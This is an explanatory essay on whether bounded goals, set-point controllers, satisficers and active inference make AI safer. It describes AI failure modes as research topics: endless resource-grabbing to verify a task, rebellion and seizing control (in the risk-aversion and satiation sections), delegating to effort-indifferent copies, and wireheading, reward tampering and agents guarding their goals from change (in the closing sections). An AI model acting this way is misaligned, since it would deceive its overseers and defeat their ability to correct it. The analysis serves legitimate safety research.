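A planning thermostat with a reference of 20 degrees seems to have nothing to gain from more power once it can heat the room to 20. But it cannot be certain of the temperature, so it has to minimise the expected squared error. For an uncertain quantity x with a reference r,

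E[(x − r)²] = (mean of x − r)² + variance of x

The variance measures how widely x might stray from its mean. If the temperature will average 20 with a standard deviation of one degree, the first term is zero and the second is 1. Better insulation that halves the standard deviation cuts the expected squared error to 0.25. Sealing the windows and sending the guests home might reduce the standard deviation to a tenth of a degree and the error to 0.01. Each improvement is smaller than the last, but an agent whose objective doesn't penalise these measures has a reason to take them all.

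The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Asking an AI for exactly a million paperclips instead of as many as possible may still be unsafe, because the AI can never rule out that it has miscounted or that its memories of making them are false. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, uses a goal of ten paperclips. Once the AI has apparently made ten, becoming more certain that there are ten is always worth more to it than stopping. Bostrom feared that such an AI would keep turning resources into machinery for checking.

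Suppose the AI scores 1 if the number of paperclips is exactly right and 0 otherwise, and there is initially a 1 per cent chance that the number is wrong. If each recount catches and corrects nine mistakes in ten, the AI's expected score rises from 0.99 to 0.999, then to 0.9999, getting closer to 1 without reaching it. Recounting raises the expected score only because the AI can add or remove a paperclip when it finds an error.

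The argument also assumes that the AI's goal concerns the paperclips themselves and not a count of them. An agent whose goal was for a counter to show 1,000,000 could confirm success by reading the counter, and would have no reason to check the pile. But a broken counter that showed 1,000,000 would meet the goal just as well.

### When the checking stops

The argument does not apply to a purely reactive controller. A wall thermostat has no estimate of how wrong its reading might be, so it has no uncertainty to reduce. Its output falls as its reading approaches the set point.

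Penalising effort can stop a planner too. If each recount carries a penalty of 0.0005, the paperclip AI stops after two, because the first gains 0.009 and the second 0.0009, but a third would gain only 0.00009. Making the penalty a hundred times smaller adds only two more recounts. This is encouraging, but it assumes every recount is equally good at finding mistakes. A fault that all the recounts share, such as a bad camera, might take far more machinery to rule out. The penalty must also reflect what people would lose. An AI penalised only for the electricity it uses will ignore the loss of everyone else's land and metal.

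A tolerance band is weaker protection than it looks, because an agent that maximises its chance of success still gains by reducing uncertainty. Suppose any temperature between 19 and 21 earns full marks, and the forecast is a bell curve centred on 20 with a standard deviation of 1. The chance of missing the band is then 32 per cent. Halving the standard deviation cuts that to 4.6 per cent, and halving it again cuts it to 0.006 per cent. Further reductions soon bring only tiny gains, but the gains never reach zero. To stop the agent, the designer also has to tolerate some chance of failure, for instance by treating every plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success as good enough. The agent is then a satisficer. Unless it also prefers less effort, it is indifferent between a modest plan that works 96 per cent of the time and a drastic one that works 99.9 per cent of the time.

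Time limits help if they apply to the whole goal. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagined an AI that has to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and so has no time to gather resources first. But it could deliver the milk and then spend forever confirming that it had. If its goal were to deliver the milk within ten minutes, it would have nothing to gain after the deadline.

A goal that repeats, such as making exactly a million paperclips every year, may also discourage endless checking. Seizing the world's resources to verify this year's count could cause an accident or provoke people into stopping next year's production. Either is more likely than the count still being wrong after thousands of recounts. This protection depends on people being able to disrupt the AI's production, so it weakens as the AI becomes more powerful.

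### Choosing between gambles

Agents also differ in how they treat risk. A reader asked Vaniver how a controller would choose between plans that might create some lives and end others. Vaniver conceded that it would need extra machinery to represent probabilities and look ahead. In the design Vaniver sketched, the controller simulates the range of outcomes a plan might produce, measures how far that range is from the desired one, and switches plans whenever a simulated plan does better than the current one. Vaniver acknowledged that the mathematical function it needs to compare plans would be the utility function. The design's comparison of simulated and desired outcomes is close to the risk term in active inference.

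When a controller minimises expected squared error, its attitude to risk depends on its reference. The table compares agents that can take $40 for certain or an even chance of $100 or nothing. For the controllers, lower numbers are better.

| Agent | $40 for certain | Even chance of $100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser of expected money | 40 | 50 | Gamble |
| Satisficer that needs $30 | Succeeds | Succeeds half the time | Certain $40 |
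| Satisficer that needs $60 | Fails | Succeeds half the time | Gamble |
| Controller with a reference of $100 | 3,600 | 5,000 | Certain $40 |
| Controller with a reference of $200 | 25,600 | 25,000 | Gamble |

The controller switches to the gamble when its set point rises above $170. A set point therefore makes an agent cautious only when the stakes are large compared with the agent's distance from it. An AI whose set point was control of the whole galaxy would have a bounded goal, but would treat every gamble on Earth much as a maximiser does. Desperation can have the same effect, as it does for the satisficer that needs $60. An AI that shuts down if its funds fall below some level has this kind of threshold built in.

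Keramati and Gutkin derive caution from how drive grows as an animal deviates from its set point. If drive grows faster than the deviation, each extra unit of food is worth less to a hungry animal than the one before, and one large shortage is worse than several small ones with the same total. They simulated an animal that started at its set point and could feed in either of two places that provided the same amount of food on average. It learned to prefer the place where the amount varied less.

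Active inference is harder to classify. Da Costa and colleagues associate its risk term with risk-averse choice in economics. Yet the heating agent with a preference of 0.9 for warmth favoured the less cautious option, a 0.8 chance of warmth, over certain warmth.

### Would easily satisfied AIs be safer?

Researchers have recently disagreed about whether it is better to limit an AI's objective or how hard it searches. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent that acts at random with one that maximises a fixed score for outcomes, where the score only approximates what the designer wants. A robot with an untrained network falls over and does no harm, whereas a very capable one with the wrong score may rearrange the world to bring about the outcome its score ranks highest.

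They prove that, under certain conditions, a safe score must contain an enormous amount of information about the designer's wishes. The minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, divided by a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any particular outcome. The division is needed because most outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to list many alternatives. For an agent that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of entries.

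The theorem covers any score that ranks outcomes from best to worst, so it also applies to a score for making exactly a million paperclips. The theorem's main weakness is its assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Human preferences have more structure than this version assumes, so the real requirement could be much smaller.

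Marklund and colleagues analyse a remedy that limits optimisation by penalising the agent for departing from harmless default behaviour. They prove that with a suitable penalty the agent can do better than the default even if its score contains little information. Developers already use a similar penalty to discourage a language model from straying far from its original behaviour during reinforcement learning. The analysis by Marklund and colleagues supports Vaniver's warning, since the danger in their model comes from the power of the search.

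The alternative is to change the AI's preferences. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would take a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. If it turned out to have bad goals, it might still prefer a reliable payment to a risky rebellion, so people could pay it not to rebel. In a reply to readers, Forethought notes that this kind of risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility, so the AI would still be a maximiser, but with a differently shaped utility function.

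The exact shape matters a great deal. Compare two ways of valuing x dollars:

U₁(x) = √x

U₂(x) = 1 − e^(−x/50)

Under both U₁ and U₂, the AI prefers the certain $40. Now suppose each AI is offered $200 to cooperate, while rebellion has a 1 per cent chance of winning a trillion dollars and otherwise wins nothing. Under U₁ the payment is worth 14 and the rebellion 10,000, so the AI rebels. Under U₂ the payment is worth 0.98 and no amount of money is worth more than 1, so the AI cooperates unless it is at least 98 per cent sure of winning. Diminishing value is therefore not enough unless the value also levels off at an amount people can afford to pay.

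The two AIs would be hard to tell apart in training because they make the same choice on the small gamble. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, point out that developers can feasibly train risk aversion only on low-stakes gambles. The protection would have to generalise to stakes the AI had never faced.

Good motives could also conflict with this kind of contentment. An AI that cared about solving a large problem, such as making later AIs safe, would keep valuing resources until it had solved it. One that feared a hostile rival might value extra resources more as the threat grew.

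Another objection is that payments would remove the warning that a failed rebellion gives, leaving only rebellions that nobody can stop. Forethought replies that an AI could reveal its bad goals in return for payment, which would give a similar warning without the damage. In the same discussion, a reader suggests that diminishing value is needed to stop an AI from burning through the world's resources to confirm that it has finished a task. Diminishing value would help only if the AI valued the resources it burned. Otherwise it could make the problem worse, because the squared-error agent wants to remove variance when its score levels off near the target, and the same levelling off makes an AI prefer the certain $40. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would not care whether it had exactly a million.

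A risk-averse AI may therefore seek more security for what it already has, and this affects a related proposal from 2026, called satiation. Some of the unintended wants that training produces, such as a desire for high marks from an automated grader, may take few resources to satisfy. Developers would identify these wants and satisfy them as long as they did not catch the AI undermining their control. They might add a small bonus for good work. An AI that got nearly everything it wanted in this way would have little to gain from rebelling.

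Satisfying an AI's wants in return for cooperation works only if the AI believes that the developers will keep doing so. If it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that they will, and an 80 per cent chance that it could seize control and satisfy its own wants, cooperating gives it a lower chance of getting what it wants, even if its wants are easy to satisfy. Developers also have to know that it wants nothing more ambitious. If nine tenths of an AI's unintended motivation is for high marks and one tenth is for power, satisfying its desire for high marks could mean that its desire for power determines what it does next.

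## What a designer has to specify

Whether an AI is a maximiser or a controller, somebody has to put its goal into a form that the machine can use.

| Design | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|
| Maximiser | A reward or utility function that scores every outcome the agent could bring about |
| Controller | A perceptual function, a reference and a gain for each variable, and a rule for conflicts between variables |
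| Active inference agent | A preference distribution, and a world model that gives its variables meaning |

The preference distribution is the least studied of these. Torresan and colleagues say that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how a designer should choose it and often just reuse the reward from a reinforcement learning task.

### One care robot, built three ways

Suppose that a robot has to keep a frail patient safe and comfortable at home.

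If the robot is a maximiser, it needs a single score that covers both safety and comfort, so the designer has to decide how much risk a given amount of comfort is worth. Suppose a walk in the garden adds 2 points for comfort and carries a 1 per cent chance of a fall. If a fall subtracts 100 points, the expected loss from falling is 1 point, and the robot helps the patient outside. If a fall subtracts 1,000 points, the expected loss is 10, and the robot keeps the patient in bed permanently. Both scores include the right items, but the second gives falls the wrong weight. The robot's behaviour changes when the penalty for a fall passes 200 points, a threshold the designer is unlikely to know in advance.

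A controller doesn't need a common scale if each variable has its own loop and equipment, but a reference can still be set at the wrong level. For example, 2 litres of fluid a day is wrong for a patient whose doctor has set a limit of 1.5. This mistake is easy to find and correct because the reference is one number with a familiar unit. Choosing the wrong variable is worse. The robot has no sensor for pain, so the designer might write a perceptual function that counts groans and set the reference to zero. A heavily sedated or unconscious patient would also meet that reference, and the designer can't fix this problem by changing the reference or the gain.

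Weights return when two loops affect the same quantity. Suppose that one loop heats the bedroom towards 24 degrees to keep the patient's hands warm, while another cools it towards 18 to help them sleep. The room would be at 10 degrees with neither, and both loops have a gain of 9. The room settles at

p = (d + G₁r₁ + G₂r₂) / (1 + G₁ + G₂) = (10 + 216 + 162) / 19 ≈ 20.4

The heater adds 32 degrees, the cooler removes 22, and neither loop reaches its reference. Doubling the heating loop's gain moves the room temperature to 21.6 degrees. The gains therefore act as weights, even if the designer never thought of them that way. On Powers' plan, a higher loop could end the conflict by changing one of the references, but the designer would then have to specify what that loop perceives.

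An active inference agent can only have preferences about variables in its world model. Suppose the robot's model includes infections but not loneliness, and the robot prefers the patient to be free of infection with probability 0.99. It predicts that this probability will be 0.95 if visitors come and 0.99 if they don't. The risk term is 0.041 with visitors and zero without them, so the robot turns visitors away. Now suppose the designer adds a variable for whether the patient has company, with a preferred probability of 0.9, and the model predicts 0.9 with visitors and zero without. Turning visitors away then has a risk of 2.3, compared with 0.041 for admitting them, so the robot lets them in. The robot would not have discovered the omission through curiosity, because information gain only concerns variables already in its model.

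These preferred probabilities are also weights. *Active Inference: Demystified and Compared* (2019) describes an agent that must cross a frozen lake to fetch a Frisbee without falling into a hole. Instead of a reward function, its designers gave it log-preferences of 4 for success and −4 for failure. The agent's preferred probability of success is therefore e⁸, or about 3,000, times that of failure.

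Any of these mistakes could occur in any of the designs. A wrong level is easiest to see in a controller, where the level is a separate number, but a missing variable is hard to see in any of the designs.

### Do many set points protect what the designer forgot?

One reader discussing Vaniver's posts on control theory suggested that people usually solve a problem without wrecking everything else because they leave all their other "mental thermostats" running. These keep them from, for instance, murdering people to use their bodies as raw material. The reader argued that a general-purpose planner, by contrast, treats everything outside its goal as available for use.

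This plausibly explains why human behaviour is moderate, but people have so many thermostats because evolution and upbringing supplied them, and some are still missing. The same reader noted that evolution did not provide limits on things that were seldom excessive in the ancestral environment, and thought this was why people get hooked on fast food. Another reader objected that many people don't get hooked. A clearer example of a missing limit is the ozone layer, which people damaged for decades because nobody could perceive the harm.

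A designer could try to avoid writing a list by telling the robot to hold everything it perceives at its present value, except the few things it is supposed to change. Visitors would keep coming as often as before. But the robot would also preserve things that nobody wants to keep. If the patient recovered and began going out in the evenings, the empty bed would count as an error. The robot would still ignore anything it could not perceive.

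Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, proposes giving AIs several bounded goals, as an animal has for food and water. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argues that this reduces the incentive for extreme actions, and that plenty of one thing should not make up for a shortage of another. A simple score for such an agent is

score = −Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − pᵢ)²

where each variable i has its own weight, reference and perceived value. With equal weights, a single error of 10 costs 100 points, while ten errors of 1 cost 10 in total. The agent therefore has most to gain by attending to whichever need is furthest from its reference.

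An omitted variable has a weight of zero in this formula, so the agent can still sacrifice it completely, however many other set points the designer adds. The extra set points do provide some indirect protection, because an extreme plan usually disturbs many things at once. For example, a robot with a set point for how often the front door opens would have a reason not to bar visitors, even if its designer had never thought about loneliness. But an agent that searches hard enough may find an unusual plan that keeps every listed variable at its set point and ruins an unlisted one.

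An AI could also evade its set points by delegating. One critic of Pihlakas' proposal imagined an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds effort mildly unpleasant. It could rent a server and run a copy of itself that doesn't dislike effort, and the copy would work tirelessly to make it more certain that the bin holds exactly 100. Pihlakas replied that an AI should be accountable for whatever its sub-agents do, and that a proper sub-agent would respect the main agent's set points. This requirement is sensible, but the designer would have to specify it too.

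### Can trained systems hold several set points?

Pihlakas built a set of small grid worlds to test whether AI systems can pursue bounded goals. In the simplest, the agent only has to collect food. In another, it loses points for eating too little or too much, and in a third, the same rule covers both food and drink. In a fourth, two agents have to share one source of food.

Pihlakas tested three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, each with three types of neural network. Each of these nine agents practised for about a million steps in each of 100 trials. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, had one practice episode and one test episode of 400 steps each. The table gives average scores in worlds whose layout changed between episodes.

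| Task | Random moves | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without limit | 0.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Food with a set point | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Food and drink with set points | −181.8 | −182.1 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| Sharing food | −87.5 | −81.8 | 11.4 | 41.5 |

GPT-4o mini and the three agents trained with an algorithm called DQN collected unlimited food almost perfectly. The other six agents scored less than half as much, and three of them did slightly worse than random moves. Once food had a set point, none of the learning systems did noticeably better than random moves. Even when the layout stayed the same in training and testing, the best trained agent scored only −72.9 on this task. A short program of fixed rules did well, so the task was not hard. These results favour building a set point into the mechanism over hoping that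 a system will learn it from rewards. The averages do not show whether the learners ate too much or too little, and GPT-4o mini's scores come from a single run. Averages can also hide rare but severe failures, and in some experiments Pihlakas saw agents perform notably well in 95 per cent of trials and fail badly in the rest.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid and gave language models only a few numbers to manage. GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku each ran ten times on four tasks of 100 steps. In the simplest task, the model had to keep one variable near a target. At each step, the variable changed randomly by between −5 and +3, and the model chose how much to add. It earned a point for each unit it added, but if the variable was more than 10 from the target, it lost ten points for every unit of the gap. Both models mostly succeeded at this task.

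With two independent variables, both models sometimes drove one of them far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept the first variable close to its target of 100 but pushed the second nearly 11,000 above target. Near the end, it earned about 325 points in a step and lost more than 100,000. In another run, it controlled both variables for about 40 steps before one began to climb. Every prompt listed the model's rewards and penalties separately, so it had the information it needed to stop.

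In another task, the models could collect two goods, up to ten units a step, and each extra unit of a good was worth less the more of that good they already had. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku took only the first good for the last 90 steps. On the final step, it gained about 0.9 points for the goods and lost 460 for the imbalance. A hint about balance in the instructions improved performance but did not eliminate the failures.

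Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying the pattern of their own recent actions, or may fall back on maximising when they are uncertain, but they did not test either explanation. They picked runs to illustrate types of failure and did not report how often each type occurred. Both models date from 2024, and current models are much better at long tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how often a new model would fail.

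The experiments show that a correct specification may not be enough. The prompts stated the right variables and targets in plain words, but some runs still ended in runaway consumption. A wall thermostat cannot drift away from its reference like this because the reference is part of the mechanism. A language model's reference is a sentence in the prompt, and training determines how much that sentence still influences the model after a hundred steps.

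### Taking the specification from people

If nobody can write out everything that matters, an AI might learn it from the people it serves. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, propose that an AI should infer another agent's model of the world and then act to conform to it. In active inference that model includes the agent's preferences. They define a person's well-being by how well events fit the person's model:

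well-being = ln P(d)

Here d is the information the person has received, P(d) is its probability according to their model, and harm is the negative of well-being. For example, Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm, becomes a preference distribution that gives low harm a much higher probability than high harm.

This approach could supply the variable that the care robot's designer forgot. If the patient expects a visit from her daughter every Sunday, turning the daughter away surprises the patient, and the robot counts that as harm.

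However, the definition gives the wrong result if the patient's model mixes forecasts with wishes. Suppose she has learned to expect pain on 95 nights out of 100. A painful night then scores ln 0.95, or −0.05, and a painless one scores ln 0.05, or −3.0, so relief counts as the greater harm. To avoid this, the robot has to work out which of her expectations are wishes. Her behaviour may not be enough to tell, since a patient who refuses a pill may dislike the taste or believe it is poison.

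Da Costa and colleagues raise other problems with their own proposal. A rock at rest can conform to someone's model of the world without helping them. A robot that understands people is better able to deceive them, perhaps for their own good, and it might override a patient's orders for the same reason. They suggest limiting what such robots can do until the robots understand people well enough. A robot that serves several people also needs a preference distribution over everyone's harm, so the designer again has to choose weights. The proposal depends on agents that can learn the structure of other agents' models, which Da Costa and colleagues say is not yet possible.

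People could instead state their preferences in words. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) uses a language model in place of the tables of numbers that usually hold an active inference agent's beliefs and preferences. Each agent keeps its beliefs and its preferences in separate written statements. Higher agents pass preferences down to lower ones, starting from human values at the top. A nurse could read the care robot's preferences and change "keep the patient in bed" to "help the patient walk if she wants to".

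The written statement would be easy to inspect, but its meaning would depend on the language model. Whatever the model treats as evidence that the patient is "comfortable" serves as the perceptual function, and the nurse cannot read that. Wen acknowledges that researchers dispute whether natural language makes a system more transparent, and warns that models may learn to produce safe-sounding text unconnected to what they do. The proposal is conceptual, and Wen suggests testing it on abstract puzzles and measuring how far agents drift from their original constraints. The runs in which GPT-4o mini ignored a written target suggest that such drift is a real danger.

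Jeff Beck, the neuroscientist who defended the free energy principle against Byrnes, proposed in the same discussion recording human decisions in some area to find how often people take each action and how often each outcome follows. An AI would first learn to reproduce both sets of frequencies. Developers would then train a second AI to achieve better outcomes while taking each action as often as before. Some improvements would be impossible under that constraint, so he suggested changing the outcomes slightly, retraining and repeating.

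For example, suppose that nurses spend 30 per cent of their time sitting with patients and 5 per cent giving painkillers, never bar visitors, and find that their patients are comfortable on 70 nights in 100. Developers might ask the robot for 80 comfortable nights with the same mix of actions. It could improve only by choosing better moments for each action. One advantage over a list of set points is that the robot would still never bar visitors, even though nobody had written a rule against it. But matching the frequencies would not rule out every harmful combination of ordinary actions, such as giving the usual number of painkillers all at once.

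Byrnes liked the general aim of AIs that keep to human norms and typical human actions, but doubted that anyone could collect the data this would require. Most human actions, such as deciding what to think about or recalling a memory, are invisible. Even when a movement is visible, an observer may not be able to tell whether it was deliberate or accidental. The outcomes people most want from advanced AI, such as new inventions, have never happened, so no record contains them. Byrnes also thought an AI would need trial and error to understand the world better than people do.

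Beck replied that his framework and reinforcement learning can express the same behaviour, and that his is more useful when an observer knows neither what people believe nor what they want. His reply does not answer the objections about data, which are much stronger for an AI scientist than for a care robot, because a care robot's work is mostly visible and routine. Beck's method therefore looks most promising for jobs that people already do acceptably and would like done somewhat better.

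### Preferences learned from experience

An agent could also acquire its preferences from its own experience, with no designer or teacher to state them. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, built agents that start with no preference between states. After each episode, an agent adds to a count for every state it has visited. On average, its preference for a state is then that state's share of the total:

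preference for state i = count for i / total count

In a test on a larger frozen lake with the rewards removed, the agents settled into a small area when the lake stayed the same, and became increasingly confident in their preference for it. When the layout kept changing, they remained uncertain about what they preferred and kept exploring.

The counting rule does not distinguish good states from familiar ones. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that agents can acquire preferences that conflict with objective goals, and they give kleptomania as an example. In the earlier frozen-lake experiments, agents that learned their preferences became "hole-seeking or Frisbee-seeking".

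A care robot that learned this way could come to prefer a patient in pain. Suppose it starts with a count of 1 each for painful and comfortable nights, and the patient is in pain on six of the first seven nights. The counts are then 7 and 2, so the robot's learned preferences give painful nights a probability of 0.78. It would then act to bring about more painful nights, which would strengthen the preference.

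The designer could prevent this by starting the count for comfortable nights at 1,000. The same week would then leave the preference for pain below 1 per cent. But if the designer had put the 1,000 on the wrong outcome, reversing the mistake would take nearly three years of nightly experience. Choosing the starting counts therefore means deciding both what the robot should prefer and how easily experience can change that preference.

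Da Costa and colleagues suggest fixing only the preference for low harm to people and letting the agent learn the others. They expect the learned preferences to serve the fixed one, so a robot would learn to obey orders because disobedience upsets people. They do not demonstrate this, and learning by simple counting would not guarantee it. If the curtains were closed on most of the patient's good nights, the robot would come to prefer closed curtains, even if they had not helped her sleep.

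## Whether controlling perception leads to wireheading

A care robot that tries to hear fewer groans could make its patient comfortable, or it could cover its own microphone. Covering the microphone would be wireheading, and a short argument suggests that every capable controller will end up doing something similar:

1. A controller acts to bring a perception to its reference.
2. A false input can bring the perception there as well as a true one can.
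3. A capable agent finds the cheapest route to its goal, and fooling a sensor is often cheaper than changing the world.
4. A capable controller will therefore deceive its own senses.

The opening premise is true by definition, but it doesn't specify what the perception is. A thermostat perceives one raw reading, while another controller might perceive an estimate of the room's temperature, computed from several sensors and a model of how each can fail. That estimate would be harder to distort, and the controller might have less reason to distort it.

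### The picture of the cup

Filan asked Kulveit about someone who predicts that they will soon be holding a cup and has a nearby picture of their own hand holding it. If they looked at the picture, they would see what they had predicted without picking up the cup, which seems like the wrong way to remove the prediction error.

Kulveit replied that a static picture would not fit the person's model of the world, though a more convincing illusion might. His evidence was the rubber-hand illusion. An experimenter hides a participant's hand behind a screen, puts a rubber hand in view and strokes both hands in the same places at the same time. According to *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, most people come to feel within about 10 to 15 seconds that the rubber hand is their own, but most do not if the strokes are more than about 300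 milliseconds out of step. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* reports that the illusion also weakens when the strokes fall on different parts of the two hands or the hands are further apart. Kulveit added that people under the illusion initially feel a little pain if someone attacks the rubber hand with a knife.

Participants sometimes move their real hand towards the rubber one. Limanowski (2022), in *Enacting Proprioceptive Predictions in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, points out that they are unaware of doing so, so they are unlikely to be trying to strengthen the illusion. *Active strategies for multisensory conflict suppression in the virtual hand illusion* describes a virtual-reality version in which researchers locked the participant's arm in place and measured the force it exerted. The researchers explain the force by active inference, as an attempt to reduce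 the mismatch between the hand's seen and felt positions. If they are right, a conflict between the senses can lead an agent to move its real hand to fit the false picture instead of exposing the deception.

These experiments show that a false input can work if it matches across several senses, but because the experimenter sets up the illusion, they do not show that people seek out false inputs. Kulveit suspected that people would fall into "wireheading traps" more often if convincing illusions were easier to make.

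Extra sensors make it harder for a machine to falsify its own perceptions. An agent can warm a single thermometer with a lamp instead of heating the room, but if it compares thermometers in three corners, it would need three lamps and might find it easier to heat the room. This protection disappears if all three readings pass through one cable that the agent can reach.

### How a controller could find a trick

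A purely reactive controller cannot look for a cheaper way to correct its reading. Suppose an electrician wires the lamp beside the thermostat's sensor to the heater's circuit, so that each unit of output warms the room by one degree and raises the reading by two. With a gain of 9, a reference of 20 and an unheated room at 10 degrees, the reading settles at about 19.5 while the room is at 14.7. The thermostat is now interfering with its own sensor, but only because of the wiring. It cannot switch from the heater to the lamp to save money, because its rule multiplies the error by nine whatever its output powers.

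Learning by trial and error changes this, even without a model. In Powers' theory, random reorganisation slows down when the intrinsic error falls, whatever the cause. If a random change connected one of the loops to a lamp beside an intrinsic sensor, the connection would tend to survive. Similarly, rats can learn to press a lever that stimulates their brains without understanding electrodes.

A planning controller can find a trick it has never tried. It needs an action that affects the sensor, a model that predicts the effect, and an objective that scores predicted readings. Suppose the objective penalizes heating by 1 unit per degree and using the lamp by 0.1 units for each degree it adds to the reading. Raising the reading from 10 to 20 then carries a penalty of 10 units with the heater and 1 unit with the lamp. If the planner's model equates the reading with the room's temperature, the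 planner won't consider the lamp. If the model includes the sensor and the lamp, the planner will choose the lamp, so a more accurate model makes this planner less useful to its owner.

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that more capable AI models find more sophisticated ways to score well without doing what their developers intended. Africa and Ting classify wireheading as the part of this behaviour that tampers with the measurement itself. An AI can exploit a loophole in a badly written test without tampering with the measurement, so this trend is only indirect evidence about wireheading, which researchers have measured much less often.

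### The delusion box

Reward maximisers face the same temptation. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" between the world and an agent's senses, which the agent can program to replace any observation with another. They considered four ideal agents, all perfect planners but with different goals:

- A reward-seeking agent uses the box to show itself the maximum reward for ever.
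- A goal-seeking agent, which succeeds when it observes a certain sequence, feeds itself that sequence.
- A prediction-seeking agent feeds itself something easy to predict, which is an artificial version of the dark room.
- A knowledge-seeking agent does not keep using the box, because a program that it wrote itself can teach it nothing about the world outside.

Ring and Orseau gave arguments for these claims, not full proofs. For the reward-seeker, let P be its probability that the box exists and R the average reward it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most PR + (1 − P), even if the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. The agent is therefore bound to use the box once

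P > 1 / (2 − R)

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent will use the box by the time it is 67 per cent sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, the agent is guaranteed to use the box only once it is 91 per cent sure. An agent that can earn full reward honestly gains nothing by using the box.

The goal-seeker is more like a controller, since it has a definite, reachable goal. Its payoff for success halves with each step of delay. If success takes ten honest steps but only three faked ones, it will use the box once it assigns a probability above 1 in 128 to the box existing. A goal with an end point therefore doesn't protect against wireheading if a trick reaches it sooner. An agent is protected when it can do well by honest means, and the same is true of controllers. A thermostat that already keeps its reading within a tenth of a degree of its target can gain very little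 from a lamp.

An agent that has deceived itself may still be harmful. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment can change. In a simplified case, the best strategy for a reward-seeker with a delusion box is the same as for an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. Similarly, a planning thermostat that relied on a lamp would have a reason to stop anyone from removing it.

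### Changing the goal or changing the evidence

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with a reward function from tampering with its input. Its example is an agent on a grid whose task is to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area.

In one version of the task, the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent passes by the user, the user will correct the function, but the agent can also change the settings itself. The best plan for an ordinary reward maximiser is to set the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collect both. In another version, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. Its best plan is to cover the view with these pictures and walk to the goal area.

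On a 10-degree day, a planning thermostat could tamper with its goal by turning its own dial down to 10, or with its input by switching on the lamp.

The remedy for goal tampering is to judge every plan by the reward function that the agent has now, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. It carries over easily to a planning controller. Compare two objectives, where rₜ and pₜ are the reference and the reading at a future time t and r₀ is the present reference:

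sum of (rₜ − pₜ)²

sum of (r₀ − pₜ)²

Under the first objective, turning the dial down to 10 removes all future error without any heating. Under the second, the same plan incurs a penalty of 100 at every step, because the room stays at 10 and the plan is still judged against the present reference of 20. The agent therefore no longer has a reason to corrupt its own goal, but it may now have a reason to stop others from changing it.

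This remedy does not solve the lamp problem, because a reading of 20 satisfies the present reference whether or not the room is warm. Everitt and colleagues note that there is a natural check on input tampering when an agent steers by the same observations that determine its reward, because it loses useful information by falsifying them. For example, an agent that covers its lens with pictures of diamonds cannot see where it is going. A designer can strengthen this check by making a controller's goal depend on sensors the controller needs for everything else. But the check fails once the agent has nothing left to do. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a fault in its satellite receiver, exploits the fault to appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

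### A thermometer that always reads warm

Soft preferences might seem to be another defence against input tampering, since an active inference agent that has them doesn't aim for a warm reading every time. Suppose the heating agent has a perfectly accurate thermometer but can use a trick to make it read "warm" while the room stays cold. The table compares this trick with actually heating the room, which succeeds 80 or 50 per cent of the time. The scores are expected free energies, so lower is better. Ambiguity is zero throughout, so the scores reflect only risk.

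| What the agent prefers | Heating works 80% of the time | Heating works 50% of the time | Trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm reading, probability 0.9 | 0.044 | 0.51 | 0.105 |
| Warm reading, probability 0.999 | 0.882 | 2.76 | 0.001 |
| Warm room, probability 0.9 | 0.044 | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| Warm room, probability 0.999 | 0.882 | 2.76 | 6.91 |

With the softer preference for a warm reading, the agent heats the room rather than faking the reading, as long as heating works well. Its curiosity counts against faking, because a reading that is always "warm" gives it no information. In this respect it resembles Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent.

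This defence is fragile because it depends on the heating being reliable. If heating works only half the time, its risk rises to 0.51 and the agent prefers the trick. The switch happens when the success rate falls below about 74 per cent, so the agent would be most likely to deceive itself when the heating was failing and people most needed to know. With the sharper preference of 0.999, heating would have to work about 99.7 per cent of the time for the agent to prefer it.

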